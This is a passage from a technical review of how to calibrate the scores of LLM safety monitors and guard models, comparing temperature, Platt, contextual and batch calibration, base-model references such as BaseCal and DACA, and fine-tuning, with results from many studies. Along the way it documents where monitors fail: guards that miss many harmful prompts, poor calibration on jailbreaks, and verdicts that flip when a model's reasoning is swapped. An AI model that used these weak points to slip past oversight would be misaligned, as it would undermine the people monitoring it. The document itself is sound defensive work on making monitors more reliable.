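In contextual calibration, the operator estimates the monitor's bias by running the usual prompt with a space or "N/A" in place of the text. The operator then subtracts the resulting log-odds, $\ell_0$, from the log-odds of every real text.

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased monitor would score an empty text at 50%. That is reasonable when judging whether a film review is positive, since an empty review is neither positive nor negative. But an empty message is harmless, so a good monitor should give it a low score, which contextual calibration would wrongly treat as bias.

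Batch calibration estimates the bias from real traffic. The operator averages the scores of many unlabelled texts, converts the average to log-odds $\bar{\ell}$, and subtracts $\bar{\ell}$ from the log-odds of each score. This leaves a calibrated monitor's scores unchanged if half the texts are harmful, because the average is then 50%. If only one text in a thousand is harmful, the average is 0.1%, and batch calibration would raise a score of 1% to 91%.

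### Order and ties

All five methods apply the same function to every score, so none can restore an order that tuning has changed. The one unusual case is Platt scaling with a negative slope, which reverses the whole ranking. A negative slope means that the monitor tends to rank the labelled texts backwards.

Correcting each kind of text separately can change how texts of different kinds rank against each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward-model score can mean different things for a coding question and a piece of creative writing, and that a single Platt fit does not account for this. The same applies to monitors. If tuning has lowered a monitor's log-odds on fiction by 3, an operator who can recognize fiction and has labelled examples of it can add the 3 back. This works only for distortions that follow a category the operator has thought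 of.

Rescaling can't separate texts that a model has given the same score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o to write the probability that an email was phishing. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. A threshold meant to keep Claude's false positive rate within 1% gave an actual rate of 4.0%. The rate stayed at 4.0% after temperature scaling or isotonic regression, because the threshold still fell between the same two values.

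Bista and colleagues got closer to the target false positive rate with conformal calibration, a stricter rule for choosing the threshold. With a 1% target and 2,000 legitimate emails for comparison, the rule flags a new email only if at most 19 of the legitimate ones scored as high or higher. Claude's false positive rate fell to 0.8%, and its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's recall fell further, from 88.7% to 56.4%, because few thresholds were available. When GPT-4o's answers were sampled with some randomness, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105, which helped raise recall from 28.5% to 73.2% while false positives stayed at about 0.5%.

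A temperature can change the order of the texts when the score is an average over several rating tokens. Suppose a judge rates texts from 1 to 9. For text A it puts 90% on a rating of 6 and 10% on a rating of 1, an average of 5.5. For text B it puts 60% on 5 and 40% on 6, an average of 5.4. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities for A become 75% and 25%, and its average drops to 4.75. The average for B rises slightly to 5.45, so B now ranks higher. The same can happen when an operator averages one-token scores over several prompts and applies the temperature before averaging. In these cases the temperature affects AUROC, so the operator should check AUROC as well as the log loss.

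### The hopeful result from 2022

The idea that a single number might correct a tuned model's probabilities goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022). This Anthropic paper mostly studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters, which were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A quick extra experiment tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

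This result is encouraging because the same temperature worked for all three tasks. If each task had needed its own, an operator would have to collect labels for every new task. The shared temperature also suggests that RLHF had mainly stretched the scale of the scores. Kadavath and colleagues note that in earlier tests of gender bias, RLHF models similarly behaved much like a base model at a lower temperature.

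They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling can't correct. Developers have since made this training much more intensive. The experiment also didn't involve judging harm, where tuning is more likely to push a model towards one verdict.

### Nine guard models with a borrowed temperature

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts, and used that temperature on all the other sets. For contextual calibration they used a single space as the empty input, and for batch calibration they used each whole test set as the batch. The table gives the average ECE on seven sets of prompts and four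 sets of replies, and excludes the twelfth dataset, which contains jailbreaks.

| Guard in Liu and colleagues | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | | |
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
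| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |
| **Replies** | | | | |
| Llama-Guard | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 | 0.236 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.237 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.261 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.221 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.384 | 0.276 |
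| HarmBench-Mistral | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.265 | 0.190 |
| MD-Judge | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 0.146 |
| WildGuard | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.186 |

The temperature fitted on XSTest did little to improve calibration on prompts. Llama-Guard improved the most, with its average ECE falling from 0.285 to 0.263, but nearly three quarters of that gain came from XSTest itself. On the other six sets, its ECE fell by only 0.7 points on average. On replies, the temperature lowered ECE for eight of the nine guards, by at most 3.3 points, but raised MD-Judge's from 0.114 to 0.145. MD-Judge was the best calibrated of the nine on replies and wasn't overconfident before rescaling, so softening its scores probably made it underconfident.

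Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts, since it improved five of the six guards. This conclusion is open to doubt because two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only harmful texts. A guard that flagged everything with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on both, so any shift toward "unsafe" looks like an improvement there.

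WildGuard's results show how misleading this can be. The model gave an empty prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration added 5.3 to the log-odds of harm for every text, enough to raise a score of 1% to 67%. Its ECE fell to 0.002 and 0.001 on the two harmful-only sets but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of the texts are harmless. On average over the five sets other than the harmful-only ones, contextual calibration improves ECE for only two of the six guards, Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard Defensive.

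Batch calibration also performs poorly on the same two sets, because it assumes balanced classes. On SimpleSafetyTests it raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.044 to 0.252, because it treated a correctly high average score as a bias.

Temperature scaling helped more when the labeled examples came from the same dataset as the test prompts. Liu and colleagues refitted the temperatures of the three Llama-Guard models on 100 training examples from WildGuardMix, one of the twelve datasets. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.199, compared with 0.260 using the temperature from XSTest. Llama-Guard 3's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.164.

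These errors are still large, probably because the three guards leaned heavily toward "safe", which a temperature can't change. On the same prompts, they missed between 35% and 61% of the harmful texts but flagged only 2% to 4% of the harmless ones. Platt scaling, which adds an offset, might have helped if fitted on the same 100 labels, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

Calibration was even harder to correct on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The borrowed temperature lowered Llama-Guard's ECE only from 0.693 to 0.656 and WildGuard's from 0.349 to 0.343. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the reply. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.494 on replies from Solar, though each group had fewer than 70 replies. A correction fitted on one chat model's replies may therefore fail when the company replaces that model.

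Pinneri and Louizos fitted temperatures for six guards on replies from BeaverTails, and four of the six fits reached 5, the highest value they allowed. Scaling lowered ShieldGemma 2B's ECE only from 0.484 to 0.322. The model classified only 48% of the replies correctly, apparently because it called nearly all of them safe. A much higher temperature would have pushed all its scores close to 50%, making its ECE very low without improving its verdicts. A very high fitted temperature is a sign that something other than stretching is wrong. The fitted temperatures for the two Granite Guardian models were close to 1, and scaling didn't noticeably help either model.

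### Tests on prompted monitors and new inputs

The best results for temperature scaling on harm verdicts come from Hu's six prompted chat models. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the safety texts, measured ECE on the other half, and averaged over 20 random splits.

| Model in Hu | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
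| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

After scaling, the token scores were better calibrated than the models' written confidence ratings for five of the six models, and they separated right verdicts from wrong ones better for all six. An operator with both token probabilities and labels therefore has little reason to prefer the written ratings.

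Most of the temperatures are far above the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used. Heavier training may be one reason, but the tasks also differ, and a high temperature can partly compensate for a bias toward one verdict, as in the eight-text example. Llama is the most likely case of such compensation, since it needed the highest temperature and still had the highest ECE after rescaling. It also still flagged 85% of the harmless texts, because no temperature can move a text's score across 50%.

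These are close to ideal conditions, since the texts used to fit and test the correction came from the same mix of benchmarks and half of them were harmful. The correction is also specific to one prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for flagging and not flagging, Llama's false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while OLMo's rate on a set of moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%. An operator should refit the correction after even a small change of format.

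Pham and colleagues tested rescaling on two kinds of unfamiliar input, agent transcripts and new policies, using the version of their small guard trained without a calibration loss. Before rescaling, its average ECE was 0.300. A temperature fitted on their own validation cases reduced this to 0.185, and contextual calibration, which needs no labels, reduced it to 0.153. Thermometer, which trains an auxiliary model to predict a suitable temperature, reduced it to 0.103. With an ECE still above 0.1, an operator couldn't trust a fixed cutoff such as 90%.

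A score can also be useless even after a large drop in ECE. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) rescaled models' confidence on nine datasets, with 1,000 labels for each. Platt scaling cut the calibration error, which was often above 0.4, to below 0.03, but the Brier scores remained high. The paper's reason for preferring temperature scaling is that it preserves the ranking, but Platt scaling with a positive slope does too. The Brier scores more likely remained high because the original confidence held little information. In that case, the best slope is close to zero, every score ends up near the average accuracy, and the result resembles the monitor that always returned 0.403.

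Rescaling can also go wrong when most of the labels belong to one class. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, adapted a small Polish safety classifier, which is not a chat model, to a set of jailbreak-style requests. Using a separate temperature for each category of harm recovered the performance the classifier had lost on these requests, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression did not. But 97% of the requests involved crime, and with thresholds fitted on them, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

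### Correcting for rare harm

Most labelled safety data contain far more harm than real traffic, so even a perfect fit on them gives scores that are too high in use. In the earlier example, where harm fell from half the texts to one in a hundred, subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds corrected for this. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of harmful texts in the labelled data and $\pi'$ is the share in the traffic, the corrected log-odds are

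$$\ell' = \ell + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose half the labelled texts are harmful, but only one in a thousand texts in the traffic is. The correction then divides the odds by 999, so a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes about 0.9%. A score of 99% becomes about 9%, and a score of 99.9% becomes 50%.

At this level of harm, the most important differences lie between 99% and 100%, where rounding causes the most error. In bfloat16, the correction changes the highest possible score below 100% to 20% but leaves 100% unchanged, so no corrected score can fall between 20% and 100%.

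The operator has to undo any stretching before correcting for the base rate. Suppose a text's log-odds should be 2 on balanced data, but the tuned monitor gives 10. For a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the correction subtracts 6.9, the logarithm of 999. Dividing 10 by 5 and then subtracting 6.9 gives −4.9, or a probability of 0.7%. Subtracting 6.9 without dividing first gives 3.1, or 96%.

The correction also requires an estimate of how common harm is. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 texts should contain about ten harmful ones, but could easily contain six or fourteen by chance. Such an error multiplies every text's odds of being harmful by the same factor, so a text scored at 0.9% might really have a 0.6% or 1.5% chance of being harmful. Checking the highest scores takes less work. Reviewers already read those texts, so the operator can compare the scores with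 the share that turn out to be harmful.

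## Using the base model as a monitor or as a reference

Most ways of rescaling a tuned model's scores need labelled texts, which operators often lack. They may be able to use the base model instead, because pretraining tends to leave its probabilities well calibrated. They can score the texts with the base model directly, or use its probabilities to correct the tuned model's.

### Prompting a base model for a verdict

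A base model continues documents, so the operator has to write a document in which the verdict is the natural next word. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) put a text in quotation marks, added a line such as "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?", ended with "Answer:" and read the score from the next token.

They tried this on sentences written by GPT-2, for six attributes such as threats and profanity. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance, while the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained to fill gaps in text, reached 87.3%. The task was fairly easy, because the test sentences were those an automated toxicity classifier had rated most and least likely to have each attribute. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" severely hurt almost every model's performance,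 but rewording the question made little difference.

The operator can also put worked examples in the prompt, such as a file of past messages, each followed by "Violates the policy: yes" or "Violates the policy: no", with the new message at the end. The examples show the model both the format and the policy. They also suggest how common violations are, so if half the messages in the file violate the policy, the scores will probably be too high for ordinary traffic. For agent transcripts, length is also a problem, since eight examples of 20,000 tokens each add 160,000 tokens to the prompt.

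Base models seem good at learning from such examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of three models on tasks where people differ, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7, even though the paper used the best of three prompt formats for each tuned model.

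Tuning harmed the probabilities more than the accuracy. On one set of survey answers, the base version of Gemma 3 12B was right 42.1% of the time and the tuned version 40.4%, but tuning raised the log loss from 1.50 to 4.10. At those losses, the base model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, and the tuned model about 2%.

On ordinary benchmarks with worked examples, tuning helped more often than it hurt. A monitor that enforces an operator's unusual policy may resemble the survey tasks more than these benchmarks, because the model has to follow the examples instead of its usual standard for harm.

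### Why a calibrated base model can still judge badly

A base model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell harmful texts from harmless ones, like the monitor that always returned 0.403. A base model also predicts what the author of a document would write, which may differ from the truth. A web page that asks whether a message contains a threat probably exists because somebody thought the message did, so "yes" may be a likely continuation whatever the message contains.

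*TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) reports that a base model did very badly without examples when deciding whether a patient was eligible for a clinical trial or excluded from it. The task resembles monitoring in that the model applies written criteria to a description of a case, though it isn't a safety task. The test set had 6,975 patient-trial pairs involving 50 invented patients, and 56.5% of the pairs were eligible.

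When Qwen3.5-9B-Base had to write "Eligible" or "Excluded", 16.5% of its answers were neither, and 44% of all its answers were right. The tuned version, which got a chat prompt, always gave a usable answer and was right 77% of the time.

Reading the probabilities of two option letters guaranteed a usable answer from the base model, but the letter A almost always had the higher probability. The model classified 0.3% of the pairs as eligible when A meant "excluded", and 99.5% when A meant "eligible".

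An operator could cancel a constant preference for A by running both letter orders and averaging the log-odds of "eligible". If those log-odds would be $s$ without the preference, and the preference adds $b$ to the log-odds of A, the two orders give $s-b$ and $s+b$, which average to $s$. This would improve the accuracy of a model that ranks well. But a constant preference doesn't affect AUROC, and the base model's AUROC was only 0.559, so averaging probably wouldn't have helped much.

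The same base model reached an AUROC of about 0.86 after fine-tuning on about 9,300 labelled pairs. The training may have taught the model the task, or the model may already have had the ability but not shown it with the original prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't try worked examples in the prompt, so their result without fine-tuning probably understates what a base model can do without further training.

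Base models did much better in Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. The models predicted from ten census facts whether a person earned more than $50,000, and each score was averaged over both letter orders. Across eight pairs of models, the average AUROC was 0.80 for the base versions and 0.84 for the tuned ones. The tuned version ranked people better in six pairs and tied with the base version in two.

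The base models had a lower average ECE than the tuned models (0.20 compared with 0.33), but 0.20 is still poor. Their scores clustered around 50% even when the facts justified more confidence, while the tuned models' scores clustered near 0% and 100%. A temperature below 1, which moves scores away from 50%, might have corrected much of the base models' calibration error. The base model with the lowest ECE, Gemma 2B at 0.14, also had the worst AUROC of any model, 0.62.

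Very little published work seems to compare a base model with its tuned version at recognizing toxic messages, jailbreaks or misbehaviour in agent transcripts, with or without worked examples. Schick and colleagues did not test tuned versions of their models. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compares base and tuned versions of Llama and Gemma models, but only on how often they write toxic text. Tuning reduced this in all four pairs, although a model that writes less toxic text isn't necessarily better or worse at recognizing it.

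A base model prompted with only a question is likely to rank texts less accurately than the tuned model, judging by evidence from other tasks. A base model prompted with worked examples is more promising, and an operator who has a few hundred labelled texts could test one with fairly little effort.

### BaseCal: taking the confidence from the base model

The base model can also supply a confidence for an answer that the tuned model has chosen. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, propose two ways to do this. The first, BaseCal-ReEval, feeds the question and the tuned model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

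$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the answer, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the tuned model answers "Marie Curie" and gives the two words probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, for an average confidence of 98%. If the base model gives them 0.40 and 0.98, the new confidence is 69%. Even this may be too high, since the base model's probability for the whole answer is 0.40 × 0.98, or 39%. Averaging inflates confidence whenever the start of an answer makes the rest easy to predict, as "Marie" does here.

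Re-scoring means running a second model on every answer. The other method, BaseCal-Proj, approximates the result without that second run. Tan and colleagues run both models on the same questions and answers, then fit a linear map, $Wh + b$, from the tuned model's final hidden state $h$ (the activations of its last layer) to the base model's. Fitting the map requires questions but no correct answers. After that, the tuned model answers as usual, and a copy of its hidden state goes through the map and then through the base model's output layer.

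The tests covered tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B on four sets of factual questions and on MMLU. The table gives the average ECE over the three models. The last column shows a supervised baseline, which uses a temperature fitted on labelled answers.

| Dataset in Tan and colleagues | Tuned model's own confidence | Re-scoring | Projection | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
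| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |

Both methods roughly halved the error on average, and one or the other had the lowest ECE among the label-free methods in 14 of 15 model-dataset pairs. But the supervised temperature beat re-scoring in 12 of the 15. The supervised temperature's poor result on MMLU is a little suspicious. For Qwen, it lowered ECE only from 0.257 to 0.226, while DACA, which also only fits a temperature but uses no labels, reached 0.070. The two probably started from different raw scores.

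Labels from the wrong dataset are less useful. When Tan and colleagues fitted each correction on one set of factual questions and applied it to another, the supervised temperature's ECE got worse by 0.089 on average, while the projection's barely changed. The projection is therefore more stable, which they count as an advantage. But for Llama, the temperature's average ECE on these sets started at about 0.06, so the increase would leave it at roughly 0.15, still better than the projection's 0.20.

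The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a version of Olmo 2 after each training stage, so we can see how miscalibration builds up. On TriviaQA, every tuned version has a worse calibration plot than the base model. ECE was 0.163 after supervised instruction tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The first stage probably caused most of the miscalibration, since re-scoring the final model's answers with the base model gave an ECE of only 0.027. The projection reduced the ECE of all three versions to between 0.027 and 0.058.

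Tan and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't erase the information behind the base model's calibration, since a linear map is enough to recover it. Miao and Ungar successfully steered tuned models with directions from base models, which also supports this conclusion.

### DACA: fitting a temperature where the models agree

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model only once, to choose a temperature for the tuned model. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), runs both models on unlabelled multiple-choice questions and keeps the questions on which they agree. It then picks the temperature that minimises the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities on those questions.

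When the base and tuned models disagree, the base model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether the tuned model is right. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 30% and answer B 70%, and the tuned model chooses A. The tuned model is usually more accurate, so A is probably right more than 30% of the time.

Disagreements also distort the fit. No temperature can lower the tuned model's probability for A below 50%, so it gets closest to 30% at an infinite temperature. With two options, every disagreement pulls the temperature toward infinity. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options. With more than two, that result can fail, for example when both models have ruled out the same options and differ only over the rest. This exception doesn't apply to a monitor's verdict, which has only two options.

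In a small sample, one disagreement between the models can change the fitted temperature a lot. If the tuned model gives a text log-odds of 10 for "yes" and the base model gives it a probability of 80%, a temperature of 7.2 makes the two match. If the sample also includes a second text, to which the tuned model gives log-odds of 6 and the base model gives 30%, the best temperature for the pair is about 18.5. That lowers the tuned model's score for the first text from 80% to 63%.

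On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject, DACA lowered the average ECE of tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting the temperature on labels gave 0.097. The two methods were even closer for three other models, but the label-based method had few labels per subject, which makes it a weak baseline.

DACA also worked on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Ai2 released after each stage of training. Before correction, their ECE on medical exam questions was 0.149 after supervised tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after reinforcement learning. DPO added far more error here than in Olmo 2, which is further evidence that no single stage is to blame in all models.

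Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, compared DACA with a temperature fitted on labelled data and with their own label-free method, which uses contradictions between the base and tuned models. If two monitors are both calibrated on the same texts, the average score of each must equal the share of harmful texts. So if one averages 40% and the other 50%, the operator knows without any labels that at least one is miscalibrated. Kong and colleagues assume that the base model is calibrated and make the smallest change to the tuned model's scores that removes all contradictions of this kind. They prove that, if their assumption holds, this reduces the expected loss whenever there is a contradiction to remove.

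The table gives ECEs on corrected MMLU questions (MMLU-Redux) and on CommonsenseQA.

| Model in Kong and colleagues | Base | Tuned | Temperature fitted on labels | DACA | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Redux** | | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
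| **CommonsenseQA** | | | | | |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

DACA did worse than the supervised temperature in all six cases. It made almost no difference for Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the base model had an ECE of 0.135. The other label-free method did well there, so calibration can sometimes improve even with a mediocre reference.

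### Applying these corrections to harm verdicts

None of these three papers tested harm verdicts. The closest experiment applied DACA to P(True) scores on TruthfulQA, where the models output yes or no for whether an answer was correct. DACA lowered the ECE of tuned Qwen2.5 32B from 0.310 to 0.052, so the method can work with yes-or-no verdicts, but judging harm under an operator's policy is a different task.

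When the monitor's answer is one word, BaseCal-ReEval's average over tokens has a single term, the base model's probability for the verdict. Once the operator converts this into a probability of harm, it is the base model's own one-token score. The tuned model still picks the verdict, but the base model alone determines how texts are ranked, so the ranking has all the weaknesses of a base model used as a monitor. If the monitor also writes an explanation, most of the tokens belong to it, and the average largely measures how predictable its wording is.

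When the monitor gives a one-word verdict, BaseCal-Proj amounts to a linear probe. The fitted map and the base model's output layer are both linear, so the log-odds of "yes" are a weighted sum of the tuned model's activations plus a constant. Unlike temperature scaling, this probe can change how the texts are ranked. Whether the new ranking is better depends on how well the base model ranks harm, because the map is trained to match the base model.

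DACA keeps the tuned model's ranking, which is probably an advantage for a monitor, but it can't correct a tendency to favour one verdict. If a tuned monitor flags most texts that mention weapons and the base model flags few of them, those disagreements are the main evidence of the bias, and DACA discards them. Discarding them makes sense on exam questions, where the tuned model is usually more accurate. It is harder to justify for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged most harmless texts in Hu's tests.

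A base model with a strong letter preference would also distort the temperature that DACA fits. If the reference had been the Qwen base model that nearly always chose A, the two models would have agreed almost only on pairs where the tuned model also chose A. The fitted temperature would then have reflected how strongly the base model favored A. Before using a base model as a reference, an operator should at least swap the labels and check that the model still picks the same item in each pair.

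Many operators can't get the matching base model, because companies that sell access to leading models usually keep the base versions private. That rules out both forms of BaseCal, and the projection form also requires the tuned model's activations. DACA needs only token probabilities from the tuned model, and its base model can come from another family. On medical exam questions, DACA with the base version of Gemma 3 12B lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. With two base models that were less well calibrated on those questions, the ECE fell to about 0.08. For harm verdicts, an operator would first have to find an open base model that is well calibrated on the task, and checking that takes some labelled texts.

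## Training a monitor to give reliable scores

An operator with labelled texts can train the monitor on them instead of only using them to rescale its scores. In the simplest version, each training example consists of the usual prompt, a text and the correct verdict as a single token, and training minimizes the log loss on that token alone.

### Log loss on one token

Training the monitor with log loss on its verdict applies the pretraining objective to a single word, so the loss is lowest when the score matches the true frequency of harm. Suppose preference tuning has left the score at 99% for a group of similar texts, but only 70% of them are harmful. Log loss pulls the score down toward 70%, while a reward for correct verdicts would push it even higher.

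The log loss also penalizes any probability on tokens other than the two verdicts. Training therefore moves probability to the verdicts from words that would begin an explanation or a refusal, so the score is no longer computed from a small part of the distribution.

The resulting scores suit texts like the labelled ones. Harm is usually much more common in those texts than in real traffic, so the operator still has to correct for the base rate. Too much training can make the monitor overconfident again, as with instruction tuning, and can also harm the ranking. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports fine-tuning models for ten passes over the data. It measures how well confidence ranks answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. This measure fell by as much as 0.290 from one pass to the next.

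A monitor can be trained on labels that are probabilities instead of yes or no. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a model to estimate, from the first few tokens of another model's reply, how likely the full reply is to be unsafe. ProbGuard uses the probabilities the other model assigned to these tokens and to the alternatives at each position. To make the labels, they had the other model finish each reply 16 times and took the share of unsafe endings. ProbGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 72% lower than that of the best existing method they tried. But they measured error against the same kind of estimated share, which the existing methods weren't trained to predict.

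### Supervised training and reinforcement learning on moderation

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared the two objectives on tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For moderation, they trained each model on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation set and tested it on the remaining prompts and on XSTest. The table gives averages over the three sizes, with their own method in the last row.

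| Model in Yaldiz and colleagues | Accuracy, OpenAI set | ECE, OpenAI set | Accuracy, XSTest | ECE, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.4% | 0.193 | 79.8% | 0.189 |
| Supervised training | 86.5% | 0.042 | 83.0% | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.113 | 84.6% | 0.153 |
| Reinforcement learning with a loss on the verdict | 88.9% | 0.076 | 85.4% | 0.103 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised training did, but its lead was only about 2 points here, compared with about 4 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Its lower ECE came from making fewer mistakes. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives a rough average confidence, which was about 99% for the starting models, almost 100% after reinforcement learning, and 91% to 92% after supervised training.

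The models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before their verdicts, while the supervised ones answered immediately, so some of the difference in confidence must come from the reasoning rather than the training objective. Yaldiz and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this effect. They sampled 64 replies per question from the starting models, and between 95% and almost 100% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.99.

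They also took a prompt that a model had confidently judged, and replaced its reasoning with reasoning it had written about a different prompt with the opposite verdict. On the moderation set, this flipped the verdict in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and the new verdict was again almost certain. The models took the verdict from the reasoning, even when it was about another text.

Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can't fix the model's confidence because the model never produces verdicts with moderate probabilities to reinforce. That is probably true, but a reward for correctness wouldn't favour such verdicts anyway, since a correct verdict earns one point whether its probability was 70% or 99%. Developers can add calibration to the reward, as MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes, but Yaldiz and colleagues instead changed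 the loss on the verdict token.

The method trains the reasoning with ordinary reinforcement learning and the verdict with a separate log loss. The target for this loss puts all the probability on the verdict if it is right and spreads the probability evenly over the options if it is wrong. The method uses an even spread because a harsher penalty could make the other verdict more likely, and the model would then contradict its own reasoning.

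This cut ECE by about a third without reducing accuracy, but the method can't fully calibrate a monitor. Suppose that after a certain kind of reasoning, a yes-or-no verdict is right with probability $a$. The target for the chosen verdict is 1 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, and the loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals the average target:

$$c = a + \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}$$

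A verdict that is right 80% of the time should therefore end up with 90% confidence. On the OpenAI set, where 88.9% of the verdicts were right, the formula predicts an average confidence of 94%, while the average estimated from accuracy and ECE is 96% to 97%. If training reached the optimum exactly, an operator could calculate a calibrated confidence as $2c - 1$.

### Repairing models after preference tuning

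*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, which attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, uses the same supervised loss to repair calibration. Its method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, takes a model already trained with RLHF or DPO and trains it further with log loss on the correct letters of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives ECEs on new questions from the same three sources as the training questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

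| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same sources** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| **ARC-Challenge** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
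| Mistral 7B | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the same sources and left the quality of chat replies about the same. So these preference-tuned models could be calibrated without losing accuracy.

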